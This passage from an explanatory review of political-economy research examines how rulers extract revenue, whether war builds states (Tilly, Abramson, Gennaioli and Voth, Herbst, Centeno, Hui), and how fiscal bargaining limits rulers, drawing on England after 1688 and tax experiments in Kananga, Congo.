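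A family that moves may have to leave its land, house and relatives, so a lord can charge more than his neighbour, by roughly as much as the family would pay to avoid moving. Lords can also agree not to accept each other's peasants, or use their soldiers to keep people in. Armed groups still sometimes compete on price, as the NDC-R did with its business tax in Congo, although firms there were probably comparing two tax collectors without having to move.

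### Leaving little to steal

People who can't move or fight may still be able to make robbery unprofitable. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) examines trade in nineteenth-century west central Africa. Armed caravans travelled from near the coast to buy ivory, rubber and wax from villages in the interior, then resold them for export. The traders were often strong enough to take the goods without paying.

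One response was to keep very little in stock. Villagers left rubber in the plants and ivory on the elephants until a trader had paid for them with cloth or other goods. He then went away and came back later to collect. This left almost nothing for a trader to steal, even when he returned to collect, because the village then held little beyond what it owed him.

Suppose that each journey costs a trader the equivalent of 5 loads of rubber and that a village has only 4 loads on hand. If he raids the village, he loses one load. If he instead advances cloth worth 10 loads and returns later to collect 30, he makes 10 loads after paying for both journeys. He also has a reason to protect the villagers, since dead or ruined people can't repay him. His stake in what they produce resembles a stationary bandit's, although he doesn't rule them.

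Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* introduces an essay in which Leeson uses this case, along with pirate "constitutions" and Somalia after its state collapsed, to argue that people can sometimes manage without a government. The African case supports a narrower claim, because credit worked for goods that villagers could leave in the forest until somebody ordered them. A farmer can't leave ripe grain in the field for months, and a family needs tools and food whether or not a trader is coming. Traders could also seize the villagers themselves, and slave raiding was common in the region. Much of the evidence comes from European travellers, who could more easily describe how the trade worked than count how often it ended in robbery.

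Villagers who hold back production until they have an order also give up whatever they could have made and sold at other times. They resemble the clans in Bates and colleagues' model who stay poor to avoid being raided, except that credit lets the villagers produce more once they have a buyer.

### Why the models disagree

In all five models, as in Olson's account, people produce less when they have to guard everything they make, and a ruler may be able to fix this. None of the models shows that he will leave his subjects better off just because he can make them more productive.

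The models differ on how subjects fare, largely because they rest on different assumptions about what happens to someone who refuses the ruler's terms. Grossman's producers can turn to crime, which pays well when *θ* is high. In Moselle and Polak's model, a strong king can make that option worthless. Konrad and Skaperdas's peasants keep only what they can protect themselves, however few bandits there are, so removing bandits doesn't help them. That assumption seems too strong, since a farmer surrounded by fewer thieves should lose less. Konrad and Skaperdas suspect that relaxing it would not change their main results, but Grossman does let losses depend on the number of predators, and his producers sometimes gain.

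Bates and colleagues are more hopeful mainly because the subjects they describe can take up arms again. But a ruler who wants to raise taxes has a reason to make rearming impossible. In their own account, a state needs private groups to disarm, and the longer people go without weapons or training, the less a ruler has to fear from breaking the bargain.

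## Whether war makes states, in Europe and elsewhere

Charles Tilly thought that some of what European rulers spent on war built lasting administrations, whereas in the models of competing lords all spending on fighting each other is wasted. A king who wanted a bigger army needed officials to list his subjects, tax them, keep accounts and supply the troops, and many of these officials stayed on after the war. Tilly wrote in 1975 that "war made the state, and the state made war." In what scholars call the bellicist theory, preparing for and fighting wars built strong states.

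In Tilly's theory, kings built tax offices because a neighbour who could raise more money might conquer them. Olson didn't stress this motive, and his secure bandit pays for courts and roads because they bring in more tax.

### Four uses of force

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly (1985) distinguished four ways rulers use armed men, each of which tended to produce its own kind of organization.

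| Activity | What the ruler does | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|
| War making | Removes or holds off rivals outside his territory | Armies, navies and their suppliers |
| State making | Removes or holds off rivals inside it | Lasting means of watching and controlling people |
| Protection | Removes or holds off the enemies of his clients | Courts and assemblies where clients could demand protection |
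| Extraction | Gets the means to do the other three | Tax offices and accounts |

In Tilly's simplified sequence, a lord first wins enough wars to dominate a large territory. To keep fighting, he takes men, food and money from the people who live there. The local nobles have castles and soldiers of their own and can keep the taxes or join his enemies, so he has to defeat them, disarm them or buy them off. The Tudors broke up the English lords' private armies and tore down their fortresses, and from the 1620s Louis XIII of France destroyed the castles of rebel nobles. With fewer rivals at home, a king could collect more tax and fight a bigger war. He also needed allies, such as merchants who would lend to him, and he protected them against their competitors in return.

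Tilly did not think kings planned any of this. They wanted to beat their rivals and dealt with each shortage of money as it came. In 1522, after losing Milan, Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5 percent interest. By 1595 the royal debt had reached 300 million francs. When Louis XIV died in 1715 it was about 3 billion, or eighteen years of royal revenue. Taxes rarely fell back to their old level after a war, partly because governments still had to pay for it. British taxes rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars.

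A large bureaucracy could be a sign that revenue was hard to raise. Prussia had a small population and wanted an army to match its bigger neighbours', so it built an immense administration. England and Holland could tax trade, which took fewer officials. Armed groups in eastern Congo likewise built more administration to tax gold-mining villages than to tax coltan.

### What the comparison with a racket claims

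Tilly defines a government as running a protection racket to the extent that the threats it guards against are imaginary or result from its own actions. A king who attacks his neighbour and then taxes his subjects to defend them against the neighbour's revenge fits the definition well. Someone who offers cheap and reliable protection against a danger he does not control is a legitimate protector.

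Tilly did not claim that all rulers are criminals or that governments rest only on force. He allowed that people might find a government's other services worth the burden of obeying it. He also admitted that the essay offered "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name".

The comparison to a protection racket is hardest to apply where several kings threatened each other. Each could truthfully tell his subjects that they needed protection from the others, although the kings together had created most of the danger. A king who disarmed alone would not have ended the racket, because his subjects would then have paid someone else.

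Tilly also used Frederic Lane's analysis of protection as a business to show that who owns a government affects whether it keeps the cost of protection down. Suppose protecting a country costs 50 and its people pay 75. A king keeps the remaining 25, so he wants the work done cheaply. If army officers run the government for themselves, part of the 50 is their own pay, and they gain from making protection expensive. Olson's model leaves this out because its ruler has no staff with interests of their own.

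In his 1990 book *Coercion, Capital, and European States*, Tilly tried to explain why war produced such different states. *Millennium of European State Formation*, a 1995 review essay, describes three paths of state formation in the book. Where towns were few, as in Russia and Prussia, rulers took men and food from the countryside by force. City-states such as Venice had little land but could use their merchants' money to hire soldiers. France and England combined the two, with a large population to tax and rich cities to borrow from, and states of this kind eventually prevailed.

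### Counting Europe's states

By Tilly's count, Europe had about 200 states in 1500 and perhaps only 25 in 1918. The first number depends heavily on what counts as a state. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Emergence of European States* (2018) gives a range of 80 to 500 for 1490, because hundreds of dukes, bishops and towns were formally independent but could use force only close to home.

*The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (Abramson 2016) maps European states between 1100 and 1790, counting any unit that could tax, had its own executive and was free of foreign occupation. There were 263 in 1490 and 215 in 1790. Most of the decline in the number of states therefore came after the French Revolution, long after the changes in warfare that are supposed to have caused it.

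The median state shrank from about 15,100 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, which is smaller than modern Malta. The average size rose from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790 because of a few very large states. Small states also lasted longer. Among states that had already survived a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th.

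Abramson argues that before mass conscription, a rich town could hire an army. In the fifteenth century, Venice had 60 percent more revenue than France and more than twice as much as England. Large states formed where there were few such towns. Because states can also help or hinder towns, he isolated the effect of urban growth by using changes in how well the climate suited cereals, which affected how many people a place could feed. Where towns grew because of these changes, more and smaller states followed.

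In *War Did Make States*, Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023) used the same borders but reached a conclusion much closer to Tilly's. They objected that a count of states gives a tiny abbey as much weight as France. They instead squared each state's share of Europe's land and added up the squares, which gives the chance that two randomly chosen places belong to the same state. If 51 states are equal in size, that chance is about 2 percent. If one of them has half the land and the other fifty have 1 percent each, it is about 25 percent. In Europe, the chance rose from 9 percent in 1490 to 23 percent in 1790.

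They then matched changes in borders to 346 wars between states. They counted a gain as war-related only if the winner took the land during or just after a war against the state that lost it. Prussia and Russia gained mostly through war. France gained slightly more land peacefully than through war, and the Habsburgs acquired much of their early empire through marriage before taking much more land from the Ottomans by force. Across all pairs of states, larger ones gained land much faster in wartime, and those that had already gained land through war tended to gain more.

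The survival figures combine opposite patterns from war and peace. Small states disappeared more often than large ones in wartime, as bellicists would expect, but less often in peacetime. Royal marriages and inheritance ended many states without a fight.

Abramson is right that the typical state stayed small, and Cederman and colleagues are right that large states came to hold more and more of Europe, largely through war. Cederman and colleagues have weaker evidence about cause and effect. A state may fight because it is already growing strong, and they concede that they cannot fully separate this from war making a state stronger. When they compared each state only with itself at other times, the effect of past conquests on later gains was too small to distinguish from zero, though the effect remained when they compared pairs of states.

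The trend toward larger states also reversed in the twentieth century, despite the largest wars in history. Two randomly chosen places in Europe had a more than 30 percent chance of being in the same state through most of the nineteenth century, but only a 17 percent chance after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. Cederman and colleagues point to nationalism and to international norms against conquest, neither of which Tilly's theory explains well.

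### When money wins wars

Conquest shows only that states got bigger, and a king could rule a vast territory while collecting little from it. The other half of Tilly's argument therefore concerns fiscal capacity, a government's ability to assess and collect taxes. Europeans fought each other throughout the Middle Ages without building much fiscal capacity. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) argues that war encouraged rulers to build it only once winning came to depend on money.

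An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose two kings each collect 50 tons of silver a year and expect a war whose winner will collect both kings' taxes. One king could raise his revenue to 70 tons by replacing the nobles who collect his taxes with officials. In peacetime, the reform would be worth 20 tons a year to him.

If money has no effect on who wins, he has an even chance of winning whatever he does. The reform raises his expected revenue from half of 100 tons to half of 120, so it is worth only 10 tons. The threat of war makes him less willing to reform, because he may be building a tax system for his enemy. If money matters a great deal, as in Hirshleifer's case where *m* is 2, he wins about 66 percent of the time with 70 tons against 50. He can then expect about 79 tons, so the reform is worth 29.

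If overcoming the nobles costs the equivalent of 25 tons a year, he will reform only in this last case. A king whose stronger nobles raise the cost to 40 tons will not reform at all, and will probably lose to a neighbour who has. In Gennaioli and Voth's model, war therefore widens the differences between states, because united countries build up their tax systems while divided ones stop competing.

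They attribute the change to what historians call the military revolution. Cannon could knock down medieval walls, so rulers built thick earth and brick fortifications that cost enormous sums. Rulers also began to keep trained soldiers and warships year round. Austria's forces grew from 9,000 men in 1550 to 253,000 in 1780.

Tax systems diverged as the model predicts. Around 1500, England collected the equivalent of about 1.5 days of a town worker's wages per inhabitant, and by 1780 it collected 15.5 days. The Ottoman Empire's figure went from 1.7 days to 1.5 over the same period. Poland's total revenue fell from half of England's total to a twentieth of it. Poland's nobles' assembly required unanimous agreement, which blocked reform, and its neighbours eventually divided the country among themselves.

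Gennaioli and Voth used 374 European battles fought between 1500 and 1800 to test whether money came to matter more in war. The richer side won less than half of the battles before 1650. After 1650 it won more often than the poorer side, and its advantage grew with the gap in revenue.

The statistical support for this change is weaker than they suggest. Their regression includes only 38 battles from before 1650, and the estimated effects of money before and after that date are close enough that they could easily be equal. They call the later effect highly significant, but it meets only the loosest of their three standards for significance. They also found that after 1650 tax pressure fell in a third of the half-century periods for divided states, compared with an eighth for cohesive ones. This fits the idea that some states gave up, though the sample has only 17 countries.

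### What kings copied from the church

Some of the institutions that war supposedly produced are older than the wars. Grzymala-Busse (2023), in *Tilly Goes to Church*, traces royal courts, chanceries (writing offices), accounting chambers and regular taxation to the Middle Ages, and finds that the Catholic Church often had them first, some as early as the eleventh century. The church had literate staff and archives, and it claimed a tenth of all income as a tithe. Shortly before Henry VIII dissolved the English monasteries, it owned about a quarter of England's land and the crown about 6 percent. Bishops served as royal judges and chancellors, so kings had officials who knew how the church kept records and collected money.

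The church also kept some rulers weak. Popes feared that the Holy Roman emperors would surround them by holding both northern Italy and Sicily. They excommunicated emperors, paid armies to fight them and allied with Italian cities against them. While the emperors were fighting in Italy, princes and towns took over taxes and courts in Germany. England's kings had less conflict with the popes and developed central courts and taxes in the twelfth century, while the empire had none before about 1500. Germany and Italy stayed divided until the nineteenth century.

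This is strong evidence against dating the European state to the gunpowder wars. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim that armed rivalry shaped states, because several popes fought the emperors with armies, and Germany finally united largely through Prussia's wars. The popes' struggle with rulers was different in kind, though. According to a review of *Sacred Foundations*, Grzymala-Busse herself describes popes and kings as contesting each other's authority without trying to destroy each other.

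The church's example explains where kings got the idea of an accounting chamber better than it explains why England's was collecting ten times as much by 1780. Kings may have copied the church's institutions and then expanded them under the pressure of war.

### Africa: fighting over people instead of land

The political scientist Jeffrey Herbst argued in *States and Power in Africa* (2000) that Tilly's account depends on land being scarce. Much of precolonial Africa had plenty of land and few people. Conquering territory brought a ruler little if its inhabitants could move away, so rulers often fought for captives instead. A war that carries off taxpayers needs no tax office in the place they came from. After independence, African governments agreed to keep the colonial borders, and a government that neglected its remote provinces seldom risked losing them to a neighbour. (In Acharya and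 Lee (2018), in *Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System*, fixed borders work like a cartel, in which rulers keep taxes high by not competing for each other's subjects.)

Statistical evidence only partly supports the idea that war makes states. In *Is Africa Different?*, Dincecco, Fenske and Onorato (2019) mapped more than 1,600 conflicts in Africa, Asia and Europe between 1400 and 1799. Places that had more of these conflicts tend to have higher fiscal capacity today, including in sub-Saharan Africa. But a history of war is associated with little civil conflict today in most of Asia and Europe, and with a lot in sub-Saharan Africa. In the paper's 2014 version, past wars also predicted higher incomes outside sub-Saharan Africa, but not within it.

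Dincecco and colleagues call the African outcome a "special-interest" state, one that can tax but serves only part of its population. The ruler McGuire describes, who favours his home region over a conquered province, would govern this way, and the province would have good reason to rebel.

The result counts against a simple reading of Herbst, in which African wars did nothing to build states. It is weaker evidence of how they might have done so, because it links battles before 1800 to governments today, and colonial rule came in between. Many of the African wars also supplied captives to slave traders, which could have left hostility between neighbours that European wars did not.

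In Africa, a long history of statehood seems to have left a better legacy than a history of war. In *State History and Contemporary Conflict*, the economist Emilio Depetris-Chauvin found that regions with longer histories of statehood have less conflict now. He suggests that these regions have more power in national government and better ways of keeping order. If African states had formed mainly through war, regions with many past wars and regions with long-lived states would probably look more alike today.

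### Latin America: loans and lost wars

Latin American governments fought each other after independence, but few of them developed strong tax systems as a result. The sociologist Miguel Centeno argued in *Blood and Debt* (2002) that these were the wrong kind of wars for building states. Most were small and seldom threatened a country's survival. Governments paid for them with customs duties, foreign loans and printed money instead of taxing landowners. The elites were divided and often feared their own poor more than foreign armies, so they had little wish to arm and organize the whole population. The wars also came before governments had much of an administration to expand, and they left behind debt.

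European kings borrowed too, as France's debt shows, so borrowing alone can't be the problem. One difference is that Francis I borrowed from merchants in his own capital, whom he would need again, and secured the loans on the city's taxes. A government that borrowed in London could default without facing its creditors at home. A ruler who expected to fall soon had even more reason to borrow, since his successor would have to repay.

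The political scientist Didac Queralt tested this in *War, International Finance, and Fiscal Capacity in the Long Run* (2019). Countries choose whether to borrow, so he looked at nineteenth-century wars that coincided with a collapse in international lending. Governments that fought without access to foreign credit had stronger tax systems long afterwards, while those that fought when loans were available did not. Borrowers had little control over financial panics in the lending countries, so this is better evidence than comparing thrifty governments with indebted ones.

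In *Bringing War Back In* (2021), Luis Schenoni argued, against Centeno, that war did matter in the region, but that its effects depended on who won. A government that wins can keep the army and taxes it built for the war, and the officials who built them gain standing. Defeat discredits those officials, and their opponents dismantle what they built. Schenoni compared the state capacity of winners and losers between 1865 and 1913, before and after their wars, and found that it diverged.

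Paraguay entered its war against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay in 1864 with a large army and a government that controlled much of the economy. By 1870 it had lost much of its population and its state was in ruins. Chile defeated Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific, which began in 1879, and came out stronger than either.

Schenoni's argument also reveals a bias in the European evidence. Europe's worst losers often disappeared, so most of the states that historians can trace to the present were winners. In Latin America the losers usually survived, so historians can more easily see how war affected them.

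His comparison still rests on a handful of wars, and states that are already stronger are more likely to win. Chile's gains also came partly from capturing the desert provinces where companies mined nitrate for fertilizer. Taxes on nitrate exports came to supply about half of its revenue. The state grew richer after the war, but it had less need to tax its own citizens.

### East Asia: conquest and imitation

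Gennaioli and Voth mention China's Warring States period, from 475 to 221 BC, as a time when constant war did not produce highly capable, centralized states. They cite the political scientist Victoria Hui, whose *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005) argues almost the opposite. In her account, the kingdoms counted their households, taxed and conscripted farmers directly, and replaced hereditary nobles with officials whom the ruler could dismiss. Qin took these reforms furthest and had conquered all the other kingdoms by 221 BC. European kings made themselves comparatively weak by hiring mercenaries, borrowing money, and selling public offices.

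If Hui is right, Gennaioli and Voth's condition is too narrow. Qin won more with conscripted farmers and stored grain than with borrowed silver. War may encourage state-building whenever better administration helps an army win, whether by raising money or men. Unlike in Europe, one state, Qin, defeated all its rivals. Its dynasty fell within fifteen years, though the Han dynasty that followed kept much of its administration.

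Korea and Japan had bureaucracies that could tax their people and raise armies by the ninth century. Chin-Hao Huang and David Kang argued in *State Formation in Korea and Japan, 400–800 CE* (2022) that both countries developed these bureaucracies by copying China. War in the region was relatively rare over the long run, and these states faced no constant danger of conquest. Their courts adopted Chinese law, ranks and records because these carried prestige and helped rulers against their own nobles.

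There is good evidence that Korea and Japan copied China, since their institutions were recognizably Chinese. The argument that war did not make these states is weaker for the centuries in question. Three Korean kingdoms were fighting each other until Silla, allied with China's Tang dynasty, destroyed the other two in the 660s. Japan lost a fleet to the same alliance in 663, then built fortresses against a feared invasion and carried out a national census in 670. Fear of China may have made Japanese rulers hurry to copy it. Korea and Japan do show that a state built on copied institutions could last for centuries without frequent wars to maintain it.

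In *Tilly Tally* (2008), Brian Taylor and Roxana Botea compare more recent wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Both countries suffered decades of war, but Vietnam emerged with a strong state while Afghanistan's collapsed. Taylor and Botea attribute the difference to Vietnam's large core ethnic group and a revolutionary movement that fought the war while reorganizing society, both of which most poor countries lack. They conclude that war today is more likely to destroy a weak state than to build one.

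### The conditions under which war builds a state

Researchers have explained these differences by adding conditions to Tilly's theory. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* lists several from the literature, including some existing state capacity, dense population, social cohesion and wars that money can decide. Queralt would add a lack of foreign credit, and Schenoni would add victory. With so many conditions and so few wars, researchers can easily find a condition that fits each case after the fact.

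Some of the conditions fit better than others in cases they were not designed to explain. A threat to survival is clearly not enough for war to build a state. Poland faced one for most of the eighteenth century, and its nobles still blocked the taxes that might have saved it. Paraguay's survival was also at stake, and it had a working administration and little foreign debt, but the war ruined it because it lost. Victory looks close to essential in a war that big, but it is the least useful condition for prediction because nobody knows beforehand who will win.

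Foreign money is a less certain obstacle to state-building than Queralt's result suggests. North Vietnam depended on weapons and supplies from the Soviet Union and China, yet it built a state that could conscript and control its people. South Vietnam received huge amounts of American aid and collapsed. The North already had a disciplined party that reached into the villages, so the aid added to an organization instead of replacing one. An existing administrative core therefore seems to matter more than where the money comes from.

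Tilly himself worried about weapons from abroad. European kings had to bargain with the people who paid for their armies, and over time this put some limits on king and army. A government that gets its weapons from a foreign patron can skip the bargaining. Its army may then be far stronger than any other organization in the country and free to seize power. M23, with Rwandan soldiers beside it, is in a similar position in some ways, although it taxes people heavily.

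The danger of war may also do more to build states than the fighting does. Anna Grzymala-Busse said of Ukraine that war creates the need for a state but destroys the capacity to build one (interview, Democracy Paradox, *Anna Grzymala-Busse on the Sacred Foundations of Modern Politics*, 2023). Prussia's history partly supports her. Frederick William I, who ruled from 1713 to 1740, roughly doubled the army and reorganized the administration while fighting very little. But he was preparing for war, and his son used the army to seize the rich province of Silesia in 1740. The new administration there more than doubled tax revenue.

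Silesia's taxpayers might not have seen this as progress, because early modern governments regularly spent 80 percent or more of their budgets on war. A tenfold rise in taxes therefore bought people far less than a tenfold improvement in roads or courts. Some of the military spending protected them, since a country that lost a war could be plundered. But a ruler under threat can usually raise money faster by taking more from his subjects than by making them richer.

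## How rulers who need revenue come to accept limits

A ruler who needs money for a war can sometimes raise more by giving up some of his power than by simply taking more from his subjects. In fiscal bargaining, taxpayers comply in exchange for limits on the ruler or services from him. Olson's stationary bandit never has to bargain, because his subjects can respond to a tax only by working less. Real taxpayers can also hide their wealth, leave, or refuse to lend, and any of these can give the ruler a reason to make concessions.

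### What taxpayers can withhold

People have more influence over a ruler when they can easily move what he wants to tax, as Bates and Lien argued in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* (1985). Suppose a king taxes landowners and merchants at a fifth of their wealth, and each group owns the equivalent of 100 tons of silver. The landowners want a war and the merchants want peace. If he fights, the merchants send 40 tons abroad, and his revenue falls from 40 tons to 32. If he keeps the peace, the landowners may be furious, but they cannot move their land, so he still collects 40 tons. Unless the war would bring him more than 8 tons, he does better to side with the merchants.

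Bates and Lien were thinking of the rise of Europe's parliaments, but a king can give merchants the policy they want without creating a parliament. He can also look for something else to tax, as armed groups did in Congo's gold-mining villages.

In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi assumed that rulers take as much as they can, given their bargaining power, the cost of collecting taxes and how far ahead they look. Pure coercion is expensive, because a ruler has to find out what everyone owns and pay men to take it. He does better with what she called quasi-voluntary compliance, in which most people choose to pay and he punishes the evaders he catches. People will choose to pay if they expect the ruler to keep his side of the bargain and other taxpayers to pay their share. Suppose forcing everyone to pay costs 40 of every 100 coins collected, while chasing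 a few evaders costs 10. The ruler then gains from any concession that secures compliance and costs him less than 30.

Such a bargain protects only the people a ruler has to satisfy. In classical Athens, politicians had to please the poor majority, and *A predatory democracy?* argues that this led them to maximize revenue much as a predatory king would.

People who cannot bargain may run away. The political scientist James Scott argued in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) that many hill peoples of Southeast Asia descended from people who had fled the taxes, conscription and slavery of lowland kingdoms. They moved their fields often and grew root crops that tax collectors could not easily seize. In *Against the Grain* (2017), he suggested that the earliest states also kept losing subjects, and that some city walls may have served partly to keep taxpayers in. Historians have questioned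 how many hill peoples were refugees, since few left records of why they moved.

In Scott's account, kings often raided for captives to replace subjects who had fled, so flight did not necessarily make their rule gentler. Subjects can win concessions by threatening to leave only when a ruler finds it easier to keep people by consent than to catch them. Scott thought this kind of escape had become nearly impossible by the mid-twentieth century, when roads and aircraft brought governments into the hills.

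### England's kings and their creditors

England's kings spent much of the seventeenth century trying to raise money without Parliament. They were supposed to pay for ordinary government out of their own lands and customary dues, which no longer covered the cost. Elizabeth I sold a quarter of the crown lands, James I sold another quarter and Charles I sold the rest, and each sale reduced later income. Parliament offered taxes in return for limits on royal power, but the kings usually refused and looked for money elsewhere (North and Weingast 1989, *Constitutions and Commitment*).

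James I offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. He then sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. In 1617 he made London lend him nearly £100,000 for one year at 10 percent interest, and the Crown did not repay it until 1628.

A king has some reason to repay his debts, since he may want to borrow again. Suppose he owes 100 tons of silver, and the ability to borrow again is worth 15 tons a year to him, starting next year. If his discount factor times his yearly chance of keeping power is 0.9, that ability is worth 135 tons today, and he repays. In a war that threatens his throne, the product might fall to 0.8. The ability to borrow again is then worth only 60 tons, and he defaults. Lenders know that kings borrow mostly for wars, so they lend little. A king who could make it impossible for himself to default could borrow more.

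North and Weingast argue that lenders came to trust England's kings because the kings lost power. Opponents of James II drove him out in 1688, and Parliament gave the throne to William III and Mary II. The king could no longer set laws aside or dismiss judges who ruled against him, and he needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan. In return, Parliament, which represented people with wealth, voted enough tax to pay for the government.

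Parliament set aside specific taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. In 1694 it invited the people who funded a large loan to incorporate as the Bank of England, which then managed the government's loans. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have failed and the government would have lost its main source of credit.

William could now afford a major war against France. The table gives North and Weingast's figures, in millions of pounds.

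| Year | Government spending | Government debt | Interest on new loans at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 6 to 30%, short-term only |
| 1695 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 8 to 14% |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 | 6.3% |
| 1720 | 6.0 | 54.0 | 5% |
| 1730 | 5.6 | 51.4 | 3% |

In nine years, the debt went from 2 or 3 percent of national income to about 40 percent.

### What changed in 1688

Critics have attacked almost every part of this account. Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, point out that few of the rules were new. The Declaration of Rights said only that parliaments should meet "frequently". Parliament had already audited royal spending, and had abolished the king's special courts in 1641. The economic historian Gregory Clark found no sign that private property became safer after 1688, and Pincus and Robinson largely agree with him. Politics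 did not become more predictable either. When the Tory party took office in 1710, financiers who supported the rival Whigs refused to lend to the new government and set off a financial crisis.

Sussman and Yafeh, in a paper also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that lenders kept charging Britain a high risk premium for decades after the revolution. This is a problem for North and Weingast, who treated falling interest rates as evidence that lenders trusted the new government.

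Interest rates may be a poor test, though. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, notes that a higher rate gives a king more reason to default, so lenders protect themselves mainly by lending less and for shorter periods. By that measure, the change was abrupt. England had no long-term funded debt before 1693 and £29.6 million by 1715.

Cox thinks time limits on revenue grants were Parliament's most important new weapon. James II had received most of his revenue for life. Parliament granted William the customs duties for six months, then for another six, then for one year, four years and five years. Cox estimates that William's income averaged about £2.9 million a year, of which at most £0.7 million was permanent. If Parliament could end the other £2.2 million in a year's time, and William discounted the future at 10 percent a year, losing it was equivalent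 to losing £2 million immediately, or 69 percent of a year's income. The equivalent figure for James was 7 percent.

William refused to let Parliament control government borrowing until 1693, when he badly needed money for the war and one of his customs grants was about to run out. Parliament also found that its threat to cut off the king's money was weak while he had troops in the field, because carrying it out could lose the war. Over time it settled on a less risky punishment, making the king dismiss ministers whose advice it disliked.

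Of these explanations, Cox's seems the most convincing, because he identifies something Parliament actually started doing after 1688. His 69 percent partly reflects the war, which greatly increased the temporary taxes that Parliament could threaten to end. But war cannot explain everything, because in 1699–1700, after the war had ended, Parliament authorized loans worth about 46 percent of royal income, compared with about 5 percent under James.

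Taxpayers gained control over the king's money, but they also paid much more. By 1700 tax receipts were three times their average between 1665 and 1685. In McGuire and Olson's model, people who take power from an autocrat cut taxes, but the Stuart kings had never been able to collect as much as the autocrat in the model. Parliament had refused them money largely because it did not trust them to spend it as Parliament wished. Once it could check their spending and punish misuse, it was willing to pay.

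### A stalemate or a strong king

The Stuarts needed money for decades before 1688, but need alone did not make them accept limits. North and Weingast think the opposition would probably have lost the civil war of the 1640s if Charles I had commanded a standing army like those of France and Spain.

Olson asked why the people who overthrew a king did not install a dictator of their own, since the job pays so well. He answered that limits arise when no group can defeat all the others, as in England in 1689, and when the groups live mixed together. If they lived apart, each leader could become the autocrat of his own small territory. England's religious and economic factions were scattered across the country. The best each could do was to accept a Parliament that included them all and to insure itself against the others with independent courts and a Bill of Rights.

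Olson's argument explains the settlement of 1689 better than it explains why England had a Parliament capable of taking charge. Parliament was already more than four centuries old by then. In *Kings as Judges*, Boucoyannis (2021) argues that lasting parliaments developed under strong kings, who could force even the greatest nobles to attend, serve and pay.

The early English Parliament was largely a court. As Boucoyannis explains in *Medieval Institutions*, kings seldom needed a new tax, but people wanted justice all the time. At most a third of Parliament's meetings before 1350 dealt with taxation, and only 15 percent did in the two decades before 1295, when Edward I summoned the assembly historians call the Model Parliament. Representation began as a duty that the king imposed on towns and counties. He ordered them to send men with full power to commit their communities, and the communities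 then had to accept whatever those men agreed to.

As evidence of royal strength, she finds that the Crown confiscated land from at least 44 percent of 317 English nobles who lived between 1200 and 1350. Before Parliament emerged, English kings also raised two to three times as much revenue as French kings, and before 1400 they could raise three times as many troops per head of population.

A king's strength can lead to limits on his power because a king who taxes his nobles gives them a reason to care about the assembly where he sets the tax. *Kings as Judges* traces how the Estates-General, France's national assembly, declined as French nobles won exemption from tax. In *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* (2015), Boucoyannis adds that merchants with mobile wealth, who are central to Bates and Lien's theory, were not the people best able to resist a medieval king. She also doesn't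 think the American Revolution shows taxpayers trading money for a voice, since the British demand for taxes led to a war instead of a bargain.

A ruler's strength was not enough to produce a parliament, since plenty of powerful rulers never had one. Boucoyannis calls it a necessary condition, and her thirteen European cases can support little more than that. She also allows that bargaining may matter once an assembly exists, which makes her theory easier to reconcile with the events of 1688 than it first appears. Medieval kings had built an institution that bound the whole country, and their weaker successors found that their opponents could use it against them.

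### A tax campaign in Kananga

European history cannot show what would have happened if the same king had not asked for taxes. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, tested the effect of asking for taxes directly in Kananga, a Congolese city of about a million people. When the national government split up the provinces in 2015, the provincial government lost its diamond-rich territory and its revenue fell by 40 percent. It decided to collect a property tax that almost nobody had ever paid.

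The government chose at random which neighbourhoods its collectors would visit in 2016. The collectors registered every owner, wrote a tax number on each house and asked for the tax, which was about $2 for most households, or a day's income. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were still supposed to go to the tax ministry themselves to pay. Weigel compared 356 neighbourhoods after violence forced him to drop 71 others.

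The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1 percent to 11.6 percent. Weigel then measured whether people had gone to a town hall meeting with officials or put an evaluation of the government in a box in the city centre. The campaign raised the share who did at least one by about 5 percentage points, an increase of 31 percent. Taking part cost people roughly a day's household income in travel and lost time. The effect showed no sign of fading an average of eight months after the collectors' visits.

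Most comments at the meetings asked for better services or more say in return for future taxes. "Erosion threatens our neighborhoods, and the government does nothing," said one resident, who saw no reason to pay. Owners whom the collectors had registered took part more than those they hadn't, but owners who had paid were no more likely to take part than those who hadn't. This suggests that people were bargaining over taxes they had not yet paid. The collectors' visits may also have convinced them that the government was more capable than they had thought, and therefore worth lobbying.

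The experiment is strong evidence that taxation makes people demand more from their government, but it doesn't show that the government gives them more. Weigel measured only what residents did, and the government was autocratic, in a country that had cancelled its elections.

A later experiment in the same city shows how little the government could force people to pay. Bergeron, Tourek and Weigel (2024), in *The State Capacity Ceiling on Tax Rates*, randomly varied the tax rate for 38,028 owners. People who owed less were so much more likely to pay that the government would have raised more revenue by cutting the tax by about a third. The existing rate was already higher than Olson's bandit would have set.

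### When African governments gave way

In *Taxation, Responsiveness and Accountability in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2015), Wilson Prichard looked for actual concessions by comparing Ghana, Kenya and Ethiopia over several decades. Ghana is the clearest case. In 1995 the government introduced a 17.5 percent value-added tax. Huge protests followed, several people died, and the government withdrew the tax within months. It brought the tax back in 1998 at 10 percent, after much more consultation. When it later raised the rate, it promised the extra money first to education and then to health insurance.

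Open bargains like this were uncommon. Prichard found that people more often resisted taxes quietly, which left an unpopular government short of money and could help its opponents replace it. Fights over taxes also led business groups and others to organize, and they could then press for other things. In Ethiopia, where the government left little room for opposition, taxpayers won less.

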